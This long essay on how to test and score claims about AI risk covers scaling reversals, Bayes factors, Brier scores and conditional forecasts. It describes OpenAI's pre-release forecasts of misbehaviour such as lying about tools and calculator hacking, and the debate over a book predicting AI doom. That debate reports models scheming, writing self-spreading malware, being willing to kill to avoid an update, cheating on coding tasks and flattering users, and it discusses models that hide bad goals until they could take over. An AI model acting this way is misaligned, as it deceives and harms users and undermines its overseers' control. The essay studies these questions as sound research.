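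The paper says in one place that larger and more intelligent systems are "sometimes" more incoherent, and in another that they "often" are. The results support "sometimes", a claim that hardly any new case could contradict. The results on easy questions count against a general rule that more capable models are less coherent. The results also count against the opposite rule, that greater capability makes failures more systematic.

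A much stronger claim is that the longer a model reasons or acts, the more incoherent its failures become. Hägele and colleagues found this with every model and kind of task they measured, including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. But models reason for longer about harder questions, and difficulty alone might make their errors less consistent, so the researchers also compared answers to the *same* question. Answers with more than the median amount of reasoning were still more incoherent than those with less, although about as many were correct.

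This accounts for the difficulty of the question, but not for whatever made the model reason for longer on that attempt. The model may have made a false start, for example, which could have caused both the extra reasoning and the unpredictable answer. Finding out whether the length itself matters requires an experiment that changes it.

When Hägele and colleagues raised models' reasoning budgets to make them reason longer, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning length therefore looks more like a marker of incoherence than a cause, and developers have little reason to expect that making a model reason less would make its failures more coherent. The test is imperfect, however, because developers don't publish how their budgets work. The researchers also think a larger budget may help a model notice and correct its mistakes, which could hide a harmful effect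 of length.

Gema and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini did better on logic puzzles when asked to reason for longer. When the models chose how long to reason, their longer attempts at a puzzle were less accurate than their shorter ones. A study that observed only those attempts would have wrongly concluded that longer reasoning made the models less accurate.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conclusion goes far beyond the cases they studied. Most of their tasks have a known right answer, which they need to measure bias. They also believe that the training objectives for these tasks roughly matched what people wanted, and they acknowledge that bias could dominate where the objectives are badly chosen. But a badly chosen objective is one of the main ways an AI could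 come to pursue the wrong goal, and exam questions give a model little opportunity to show that it has one.

The share of error is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts, always in the same dangerous way, may be worse than one that fails 50 times in different, harmless ways. Even if the finding about variance is correct, the most serious risk could be unchanged.

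### A count of reversals

Four selected claims can't show how often a trend with model size reverses. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, come closer to a systematic count, though of tasks rather than published claims. They tested 19 vision-language models, which process images as well as text, from four families, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 200 billion parameters. Each model answered 29,386 questions from standard benchmarks, with any extended reasoning switched off.

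The comparison covered every pair of models within a family on each category of question. Each pair's score was the number of questions that only the smaller model got right minus the number that only the larger one got right. For example, in a jigsaw task with 150 questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters got 45 right that a 30-billion-parameter one got wrong, and the reverse was true of 9. The smaller model was ahead by 36 questions, or 24 percentage points.

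A comparison counted as a reversal if the smaller model led by at least five questions in a category with at least 20. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The other 96.4% include ties and narrow leads for the smaller model, so the larger model did not win all of them. The five-question threshold equals 25 percentage points in a category of 20 questions but less than half a point in the largest category.

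Some of the reversals are probably due to chance. Only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. Others depend on how size is measured. The 30-billion-parameter model in the jigsaw example uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, fewer than the smaller model uses. When models of this type were excluded, 193 reversals remained. The best evidence that many are real is that 13 categories showed reversals in at least three of the four families.

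A reversal between two models was rarely part of a steady decline. In 87% of the 171 combinations of family and category with at least one reversal, accuracy both rose and fell as size increased. This resembles what Wei and colleagues found, and it is a reason not to extend a trend from two or three sizes to the next model. The 3.6% figure is not a failure rate for claims about risk, since the comparisons are of benchmark accuracy, many share a model, and none was chosen because an author had published a claim about it.

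The table compares the four published claims.

| Claim | Supporting cases | New cases | Result | What the hedge covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models may do worse on some tasks (McKenzie and colleagues) | 11 prize-winning tasks, models from several developers | PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters | Four tasks still worsened, six were U-shaped, one improved | "May" allowed for every result, but gave no forecast for larger models |
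| Awareness of testing grows predictably with size (Chaudhary and colleagues) | A reported 15 models from four families | 11 models from three families (Manek) | Uneven in Qwen 2.5, falling in Gemma 2 | Leaving out contaminated families covered Qwen but not Gemma 2 |
| Larger models are easier to corrupt (Wan and colleagues) | Three sizes of one model | 24 models in eight series (Bowen and colleagues), then models trained from scratch (Souly and colleagues) | Generally true with equal datasets, except in Gemma 2; no clear effect of size with an equal number of bad documents | Nobody had said whether the number or the share should stay equal |
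| More intelligent systems are less coherent (Sohl-Dickstein) | A survey of people's rankings | Language models and small trained networks (Hägele and colleagues) | Less incoherent with size on easy questions, perhaps more on the hardest | "Sometimes" allowed for almost any result |

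## Turning a hedged claim into a forecast that can be scored

Claims hedged with "may" or "sometimes" fit almost any result on a new model. Without those words, a claim that some harm will increase, with no amount given, is a direction-only prediction. It can turn out wrong, but it is a much easier test to pass than it looks.

### What a correct direction is worth

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) imagined two urns, one holding every theory in some field of psychology and the other every possible experiment. Someone draws one of each at random and arbitrarily declares that the theory predicts a higher result in the first group of subjects than in the second. Two groups almost never have exactly equal results, so with enough data the experimenter will find out which is higher. A worthless theory therefore gets the direction right half the time.

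Better experiments make a prediction of direction alone a weaker test of a theory. A theory in physics usually predicts a number, which is harder to match when instruments improve. In psychology, better instruments and larger samples make the experimenter more likely to detect whatever difference exists, so the chance that the result supports a worthless theory rises towards one half. Meehl compared this to a theory of the weather that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

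The argument depends on almost everything being correlated with everything else. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, supported this with a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors answered in 1966. He and David Lykken compared 15 variables in pairs, and all 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relationship. Students without siblings, for example, were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. The correlations were real, but their causes were complicated and had nothing to do with any theory under test. Meehl called these background correlations the crud factor. He calculated that if the average correlation in a field is 0.30 and a typical study compares two groups of 37 people, a worthless theory has about a one in three chance of producing a significant result in the predicted direction, rather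 than the one in twenty that readers might expect from the usual 5% threshold.

By 1990 Meehl applied the argument mainly to studies that don't assign people to different treatments. Most comparisons between AI models are like this. A developer's large model differs from its small one in many ways, so almost any behaviour researchers measure will probably differ too, in one direction or the other.

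Correctly predicting the direction of one result is only weak evidence for a claim, as its Bayes factor shows. A Bayes factor is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a true generalization about model size would predict the direction correctly in 80% of new model families, and a worthless one in 50%. Each correct prediction then has a Bayes factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each incorrect one has a Bayes factor of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

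If the families are independent, the factors multiply. Five successes give 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, while four successes and a failure give 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 2.6. One failure cancels two successes almost exactly. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would be 91% sure of the generalization after five successes, but only 72% sure after four successes and a failure. Real model families share data and methods, so the evidence is probably weaker than calculated here.

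The 50% success rate for a worthless claim is also an assumption, and for model size it may be too low. Larger models do better on most tests of ability, and many harmful behaviours require some ability. If three-quarters of the behaviours that researchers measure become more frequent with size, someone who predicts a rise without any good reason will be right 75% of the time. Each success then has a Bayes factor of only 0.8 ÷ 0.75 = 1.07, and five successes together give 1.4. An author should find out how often the same direction is right for outcomes picked without any theory before treating a correct direction as support for the claim.

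### Harder tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim is supported only if it passes a severe test. According to *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), this is a test that would probably have found evidence against the claim if the claim were false. Checking the direction in one new family isn't a severe test, because a worthless claim has an even chance of passing.

A worthless claim has a 50% chance of getting the direction right in each new family, and the true generalization has an 80% chance. If the researcher required the right direction in all five new families, she would reject the worthless claim 97% of the time, but she would also reject the true one 67% of the time. If she required at least four out of five, she would reject the worthless claim 81% of the time and accept the true one 74% of the time. She has to choose the rule before she sees the results.

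Mayo also warns against cherry-picking. If a researcher measures five unrelated behaviours in a new family and reports whichever one rose, she will have a success to report 97% of the time even if her claim is worthless. She would also almost always have one if the generalization were true, so the correct Bayes factor for her reported success is about 1.03, not 1.6.

Predicting a size as well as a direction makes a test severe much more quickly. Suppose a researcher predicts that a tenfold increase in model size will raise a risk score by between 0.05 and 0.15. Assume that if her generalization is true, this prediction will be right in 60% of new model families. If it is worthless, the change is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, so the prediction will be right only a sixth of the time. Each success then has a Bayes factor of 3.6. Two successes give a combined factor of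 about 13, which is higher than the factor from five correct predictions of direction alone.

Many authors don't know enough to predict a range, but they can name a minimum. Meehl describes a theorist who can't say how strong a correlation should be, but who admits that anything below 0.35 would count strongly against his theory. This works only if the study is large enough to find such a correlation reliably. Meehl compares using a study that would miss it 40% of the time to testing for acid with litmus papers when 40% of them give the wrong answer.

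### Writing the forecast down

To turn a hedged claim into a forecast, its author has to settle seven things. The table does this for the claim that, other things being equal, long tasks make AI models disobey their instructions.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The contrast in the factor | Two versions of each task, one that takes a skilled person an hour and one that takes eight hours |
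| The outcome measure | The share of attempts in which the model breaks any of three instructions it received at the start, according to a fixed checking program |
| The population | The most capable model in each of the first ten new families released next year that outsiders can test |
| What is held equal | The instructions, the tools and the model's settings, but not the amount of text or the number of chances to disobey, which result from length |
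| The smallest effect that counts | A rise of 2 percentage points |
| The exceptions allowed | Models whose developer documents a program that repeats the instructions |
| The probability | 80% for each model |

An author who gives a probability no longer needs to hedge by saying that long tasks "tend to" cause disobedience, because she has already said how often she expects to be wrong.

The other entries stop her from explaining away a failure. Meehl pointed out that researchers never derive a prediction from a theory alone. They also need assumptions about their instruments and subjects, a *ceteris paribus* clause, and the assumption that everyone carried out the experiment properly. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. With three extra assumptions, each independently 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three hold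 is only 51%, so the author would nearly always have something plausible to blame. Writing the assumptions down commits her to counting the failure, even though they may still be false.

She also needs enough attempts. If a model disobeys in 2% of short tasks and 6% of long ones, the true rise is 4 percentage points. With 100 attempts at each length, chance would push the measured rise below 2 points almost one time in five. With 1,000 attempts at each length, this would happen about one time in a hundred.

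Suppose she runs the test and finds that two of the ten models have a documented reminder program. She sets them aside, as she said she would. Of the other eight, six disobey at least 2 points more often on long tasks, and two do not.

### Scoring it

The Brier score is a standard way to grade probability forecasts. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, give it as

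B = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (f − o)².

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Each of the author's six successes scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of her two failures scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Her overall score is the average, (6 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 8 = 0.19. If she could have excluded the two failures as exceptions after seeing the results, her score would have been 0.04, so she has to list any exceptions in advance. Anyone who had given an 80% chance that awareness of testing would rise with size in Gemma 2 would have scored 0.64, because it fell.

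An author gets the lowest, and so best, expected Brier score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 80%, she expects a score of 0.16 from saying so, 0.20 from saying 100%, and 0.25 from saying 50%. However, no fixed score separates good forecasts from bad ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an event that happens 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% will average 0.21, and can improve only by learning which cases are more likely than others. A score of 0.19 therefore means little until it is compared with the score from a simple method, such as always forecasting the rate seen in earlier models.

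The Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts were, and the Bayes factor measures how strongly the results support the claim behind them. If a worthless claim had an even chance of passing the test in each model, six successes and two failures would give a Bayes factor of only 2.7. But the author required a rise of at least 2 points. If a worthless claim would pass that test in just 30% of models, the same results give a factor of about 29, so specifying how large the effect had to be makes them much stronger evidence for her claim.

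### A good fit to the past

An author still needs to do all this when her factor is already a statistically significant predictor in existing data. Political scientists mistakenly relied on significance when they studied civil wars. *The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) argues that large statistical studies had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about when a war would break out.

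A risk factor can be highly statistically significant and still barely improve a forecast. In an invented set of 10,000 country-years, each covering one country for one year, half have some risk factor. A war starts in 2% of those and 1% of the others, a difference of about four standard errors. A forecaster who didn't know about the factor would give every country a 1.5% chance of war and get a Brier score of 0.01478. One who did would forecast 2% where the factor was present and 1% elsewhere, and get 0.01475.

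The factor would be of some use to an organisation that could send observers to only half the countries. If it chose the countries with the factor, it would have observers at two-thirds of the wars. But nobody could use the factor to predict with any confidence where the next war would start, and a factor that doubles the chance of a rare AI failure would have the same limitation.

A model can also fit past cases well simply because it is flexible enough to match them. Ward and colleagues want researchers to routinely test their models on cases they didn't use to build them. They think that until this happens, the field will struggle to get beyond broad statements that national income per person and population matter.

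The researcher should hold back whole families of AI models, not just some of the prompts. If she has eight families, she can fit her trend to seven, predict the eighth, and repeat this until she has predicted each one. Even this is easier than real forecasting, because she may have chosen her measure after seeing all eight families, and next year's models may differ from all of them.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

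Some forecasts can't be scored in time to be useful. If someone gives AI a 4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, the answer will come too late to guide any decision, and if extinction happens, no one will be alive to score the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers would change people's estimates of such risks.

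Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with very good forecasting records. From the interviews they produced 75 forecasting questions, using a method they call conditional trees. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100 given different answers to the questions.

A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecaster's estimate a lot. For example, a forecaster might put the risk at 4% and give some event a 25% chance of happening by 2030. If it happened, she would raise her estimate to 10%, and if it didn't, she would lower it to 2%. Her figures are consistent, because 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. On average, the answer would change her estimate by 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 percentage points. A question that would leave her estimate between 3.9%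 and 4.1% whatever the answer is hardly worth asking.

By the institute's own measure of informativeness, the average question from the trees resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). This result comes from only eight people and measures how much they *expect* to change their minds, and they could be wrong about what the answers show. The public can now try questions of this kind in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of ten on the forecasting website Metaculus.

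The institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 20% by 2100. The sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point. Most of their disagreement was apparently about things that no event before 2030 would settle. Accurate forecasts of next year's models might therefore not persuade either side about 2100.

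Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for claims about causes. "The risk is higher given X" means that X is a marker of higher risk, not that X raises the risk. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident, and governments sign a treaty restricting AI 80% of the time after an incident and 10% of the time otherwise.

| Invented risk of a later catastrophe | No treaty | Treaty |
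|---|---|---|
| After a serious incident | 10% | 6% |
| Without a serious incident | 1% | 0.6% |
| Overall | 1.5% | 4.2% |

Suppose a treaty cuts the risk of catastrophe by 40%, whether or not there has been an incident. Governments usually sign such a treaty after something has gone badly wrong, so a forecaster who learns only that they have signed should raise her probability of catastrophe. Her forecasts with and without a signed treaty could both score well, but a government that read them as advice would refuse to sign a treaty that reduces the risk.

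To forecast a factor's effect, an author has to include the background in the condition, for example by asking about the treaty separately for worlds with and without an incident. Forecasting the result of an experiment is better still, as in the forecast about long tasks, where the researcher decides which tasks are long.

A conditional forecast also can be scored only if its condition comes true. The treaty in the example has a 24% chance of existing, so there is a 76% chance that the forecast of what would follow it can't be scored.

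### Predicting misbehaviour before a release

Developers have begun to make scoreable forecasts about their own models. The most detailed attempt is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They took conversations between users and an existing model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another AI model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies was the forecast, and after the release the researchers graded real conversations in the same way.

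The main forecasts concern GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The researchers also applied the method to earlier releases after the fact. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
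| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Showing awareness of evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The Brier score is nearly useless for events this rare. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low, but the squared difference between the forecast and observed rates is only about 0.0000001. Williams and colleagues therefore mostly report ratios, and their formal tests use a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the more surprising it makes the observed number of cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

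The researchers tested whether their simulation could predict if a rate would rise or fall, and compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases and nine kinds of forbidden content, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and the existing tests got 16. Among the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got 12 right and the existing tests got 7.

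Under the earlier assumptions, 20 successes and 7 failures give a Bayes factor of about 20 in favour of a method that is right 80% of the time over a coin toss. The existing tests had 16 successes and 11 failures, which gives a factor of about 0.08 and is strong evidence against them. But three of those failures were ties, because the tests found no extremist content from either model. Without the ties, the factor is 1.2, which is almost no evidence either way. Several kinds of content also rose or fell together at each release, so there were fewer than 27 independent trials.

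Assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the last model was a harder baseline to beat. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Its success with lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure with fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, however, because assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

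The timing of the forecasts matters too. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Later they corrected and openly reported two errors, both of which had made their method look better against its rivals. The forecasts made before the release did not beat either rival by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.64 against no change, 0.13 against the existing tests). The revised ones clearly beat the existing tests (p = 0.006), but after the corrections that result was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers say it shouldn't count as confirmatory.

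They also looked at why the forecasts were wrong. When they had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so much of the error came from an unrealistic simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Better engineering might therefore help a good deal, but it wouldn't fix the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses a subtle kind of lie when measuring both the forecast and the outcome, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low.

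Models rarely recognise the method's simulated conversations as tests. This is a clear advantage, because a forecast based on tests that a model can recognise may describe only how it behaves when tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those in each set of traditional tests.

Outsiders can't repeat the work with OpenAI's private data, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time. These results were better than expected, since OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post that there was little reason to think such old conversations would work. The 64% is above chance, but as evidence it is closer to Meehl's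 coin toss than to the 80% assumed earlier.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a disaster could easily be rarer than that. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for it, an approach other researchers explored in 2025 and 2026. For example, if a tester makes risky conversations 100 times as common in the sample as in real use, she can count each failure in them as a hundredth of one. But she has to know which conversations are risky, and a new kind of model may fail in different ones.

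Unlike claims about risk factors, these forecasts require a finished model and conversations resembling those it will have, so that the developer can simulate its release. The researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. A forecast based on a model's size or the length of its task can be much cruder, but a developer can make it before deciding whether to train the model.

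## Claims about AI systems that do not exist yet

Some of the most alarming claims about AI concern systems that nobody has built. Omohundro's claim, for example, applies only to "sufficiently advanced" systems. That phrase is a *scope hedge*, because it limits which systems the claim covers. If it excludes every existing system, nothing an existing system does can refute the claim.

Scope hedges can be reasonable. "This shelf will break under a load of 100 kilograms" is a clear claim, even though putting 50 kilograms on the shelf can't refute it. Whether the lighter load gives any warning depends on how the shelf would break. A wooden shelf sags first, so anyone who thinks it is close to breaking should expect to see it sag, but a glass shelf hardly bends before it shatters. Anyone who claims that AI will become dangerous above some level of capability therefore has to explain whether weaker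 systems should show signs of the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known recent claim of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if developers trained a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like current methods, it would have preferences very different from ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that nobody can test this theory. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the argument, since their critics say that their work will destroy the world.

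### The charge

Barnett and colleagues ask that predictions about future systems follow from a theory that is supported by evidence and makes testable predictions about earlier systems. Otherwise, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. Their demand is fair here because the book's thesis is about the results of training methods that developers already use.

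The book supports its thesis by comparing training with evolution. It would have been hard to predict that natural selection would produce a species that enjoys ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as hard to predict what a trained AI will pursue once it has more power. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every parameter of a model directly. They prefer to compare training with upbringing, where a person raised among people who all think lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

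One commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that developers do change every parameter, but by a rule simple enough to fit into DNA, and that they choose what to reward largely by seeing what works. Developers can change every number in a model without knowing which changes would give it good goals. In a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. adds that people also break rules they grew up with, such as those against extramarital sex. Neither comparison settles how closely training controls a model's goals, which makes evidence from actual models more important.

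The closest thing Barnett and colleagues found to such evidence is a list of six cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the book's online supplement. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a staged scenario, nine out of ten models showed, or acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, Grok behaved like a Nazi, ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and several chatbots reinforced their users' delusions. According to the supplement, these cases are just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

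Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are human, since people cheat, flatter and blackmail, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that a "human drives" theory fits the list better, and add that the behaviours are rare.

However, a model trained on human writing would probably misbehave in human-looking ways whatever its underlying goals, so these six cases are a poor test of either theory. Behaviour that people don't show would be a better test. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives examples that the essay doesn't discuss. Models left talking to each other drift into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K. mentions GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals. These cases favour "alien" over "human", but a model with strange habits doesn't necessarily have strange goals.

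Human drives would not make a superintelligence safe, either. S.K. points out that making an AI with human drives safe might be no easier than stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis. In the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay, another reader argued that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because that person's preferences would probably be selfish. Someone else objected, correctly, that this is no longer the book's argument. The difference matters when judging whether the predictions were right, because a finding that AI has human drives would refute "AI will have alien goals", but "AI will pursue goals that its developers didn't intend" could still be true.

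The last part of the charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat any evidence against their theory as compatible with it. Millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, then claimed their theory had always allowed for it.

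### Predicting the end but not the path

Defenders of the book reply that an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, another page of the supplement, distinguishes "easy calls" from "hard calls" and claims to make only a few of the easy ones. Researchers can extend a line on a graph of AI progress, but nobody knows which point on the line corresponds to the ability to kill everyone. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

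The same page lists forecasts that went wrong. Between 2021 and 2023, the Metaculus community moved its forecast for the first truly general AI from 2049 to 2033. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AIs did so that July. These errors are good evidence that timing is hard to predict, but they don't show that the outcome is easy to predict.

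People in online discussions often defend this reply by saying that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 although they can't predict the weather two months ahead. Another example is a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion.

Critics answer that these predictions come with others that we can check sooner. A climate model that covers 2100 also covers 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear next month. We can test the prediction about the atom on a large sample, half of which should decay in the first minute. Szilard could test his warning early too. In March 1939, he and Walter Zinn found that a splitting uranium atom releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. If they had found none,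 his warning would have been much less convincing.

The comparison with climate is a good reason for Yudkowsky and Soares not to give dates, but their theory should still make some early predictions. It should have an equivalent of the neutrons, such as a measurable sign that training produces goals nobody intended.

### How much good behaviour counts for

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues in its supplement that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers kept training it until it seemed friendly. The supplement adds that a model can play a sea captain without becoming one. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would discredit anyone's good behaviour. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

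The colleague differs from the model in two ways. First, poisoners are known to be very rare among office workers, so we don't need the cookies as evidence that the colleague is harmless. With the model, the two sides dispute how often training produces hidden goals. Second, the model, unlike the colleague, has spent months being rewarded for every sign of good intentions.

Good conduct in unfamiliar situations is better evidence that a model has good goals than its saying that it wants to help. Suppose 99% of models with good goals would say this, and so would 98% of models with other goals. The statement would then have a Bayes factor of only 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.01. If a model with good goals behaves well in 95% of unfamiliar situations and a model with other goals does so in 80%, each success has a Bayes factor of about 1.19, and 20 successes have a combined factor of about 31. Everyday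 use by millions of people could therefore provide strong evidence, as Barnett and colleagues claim.

The calculation assumes that a model with bad goals misbehaves at random. A model that would misbehave only when it had a real chance of taking over might otherwise act just like one with good goals. Both would then be equally likely to behave well all 20 times, and the combined factor would be 1. S.K. makes this point, noting that no existing model could survive without people or seize power. On that view, we would expect to have seen no plots so far under either theory.

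This defence requires anyone who raises their confidence when models misbehave to lower it when models don't. Suppose someone gives the alien-drives theory a 50% chance before seeing any test results. They expect cases like the six on the list to turn up 80% of the time if the theory is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Finding such cases should raise their confidence to 67%, and finding none should lower it to 25%. If finding no such cases would have left them at 50%, finding the six can't raise their confidence either.

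S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying there is a decent chance that companies will eventually stop chatbots from feeding delusions, using patches that "push the weirdness further from view". He deserves some credit if this forecast comes true. But if delusions caused by chatbots count as evidence of alien drives, and their disappearance counts as concealment, then neither result counts against the theory.

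### "Fine until it isn't"

Two people who disagree about AI risk argued over this problem in an online forum. The pessimist compared AI to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that seemed to be thriving until it collapsed in 2022, and expected AI to look great until it exploded. The optimist replied that "anything can happen before the explosion" is a weakness in a theory, and that a rival theory that correctly predicts how current models behave should gain credibility at its expense. The pessimist thought they would both make much the same short-term predictions and so earn the same credit.

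The pessimist is right if both sides make the same prediction. If both give a 90% chance that next year's models will look fine, and the models do, the Bayes factor is 1. "It will look fine" is also a more definite prediction than "anything can happen", and it would fail if the models behaved badly.

The optimist is right about theories that do permit any result. Suppose next year's models could produce four possible results. A vague theory gives each a 25% chance, while a sharper one gives the first 70% and each of the others 10%. If the first occurs, the evidence favours the sharper theory by a factor of 0.70 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8, and three such successes give a factor of about 22. These results don't refute the vague theory, but they support it much less than the sharper one. Each time the sharper theory missed, the evidence would favour the vague theory by a factor of 2.5, so its supporters can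 still hope that later results will make up the difference.

A prediction's value as evidence also depends on the reasoning behind it. The pessimist may expect models to look fine simply because last year's did. If that forecast is correct, it supports extrapolating from trends but not the theory of the explosion. Similarly, the optimist's successes with chatbots bear on superintelligence only if the same mechanism will be at work there. Another participant compared the dispute to judging someone's theory of Go by looking at a chess move.

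The optimist's best example was GPT-4. A fairly simple method, training on human ratings of its answers, worked well to get it to help people as they intended. Many people had argued that it is very hard to specify what humans want, which suggests this should have been hard. One participant admitted that in 2019 they had thought it might need much more elaborate methods. Another said they would have predicted GPT-4's behaviour correctly, but nobody can check this without a written forecast from the time.

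That participant went on to say that this kind of training should fail in systems that understand their own situation very well, act with great independence, and reason in ways people can't read. This is a much better scope hedge than "sufficiently advanced" because researchers can look for all three features without waiting for a disaster.

A theory can be true before anyone can test it. Before the telescope, someone who claimed that the planets were worlds like ours would have been right. The sensible objection at the time was that the idea seemed improbable to begin with, not that it had failed a test. In the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader argued that many claims about AI risk have to rest on logic for now. If a person can already work out how a model might deceive its trainers, a more capable model could do the same.

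This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it shows only that a future model *could* deceive its trainers, whereas the book claims that everyone *will* die. Without a test, that claim can be only as probable as the arguments for it make it, and those arguments include a disputed comparison with evolution. The objection that the claim can't be tested therefore weakens the book's confidence much more than its warning.

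### Repairing a theory

In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists rightly protect their central ideas from awkward results by changing other assumptions. He would therefore not have expected Yudkowsky and Soares to give up their theory because language models turned out to be helpful. He judged a line of research by whether such changes lead to new predictions, calling it progressive if they do and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only account for facts already known.

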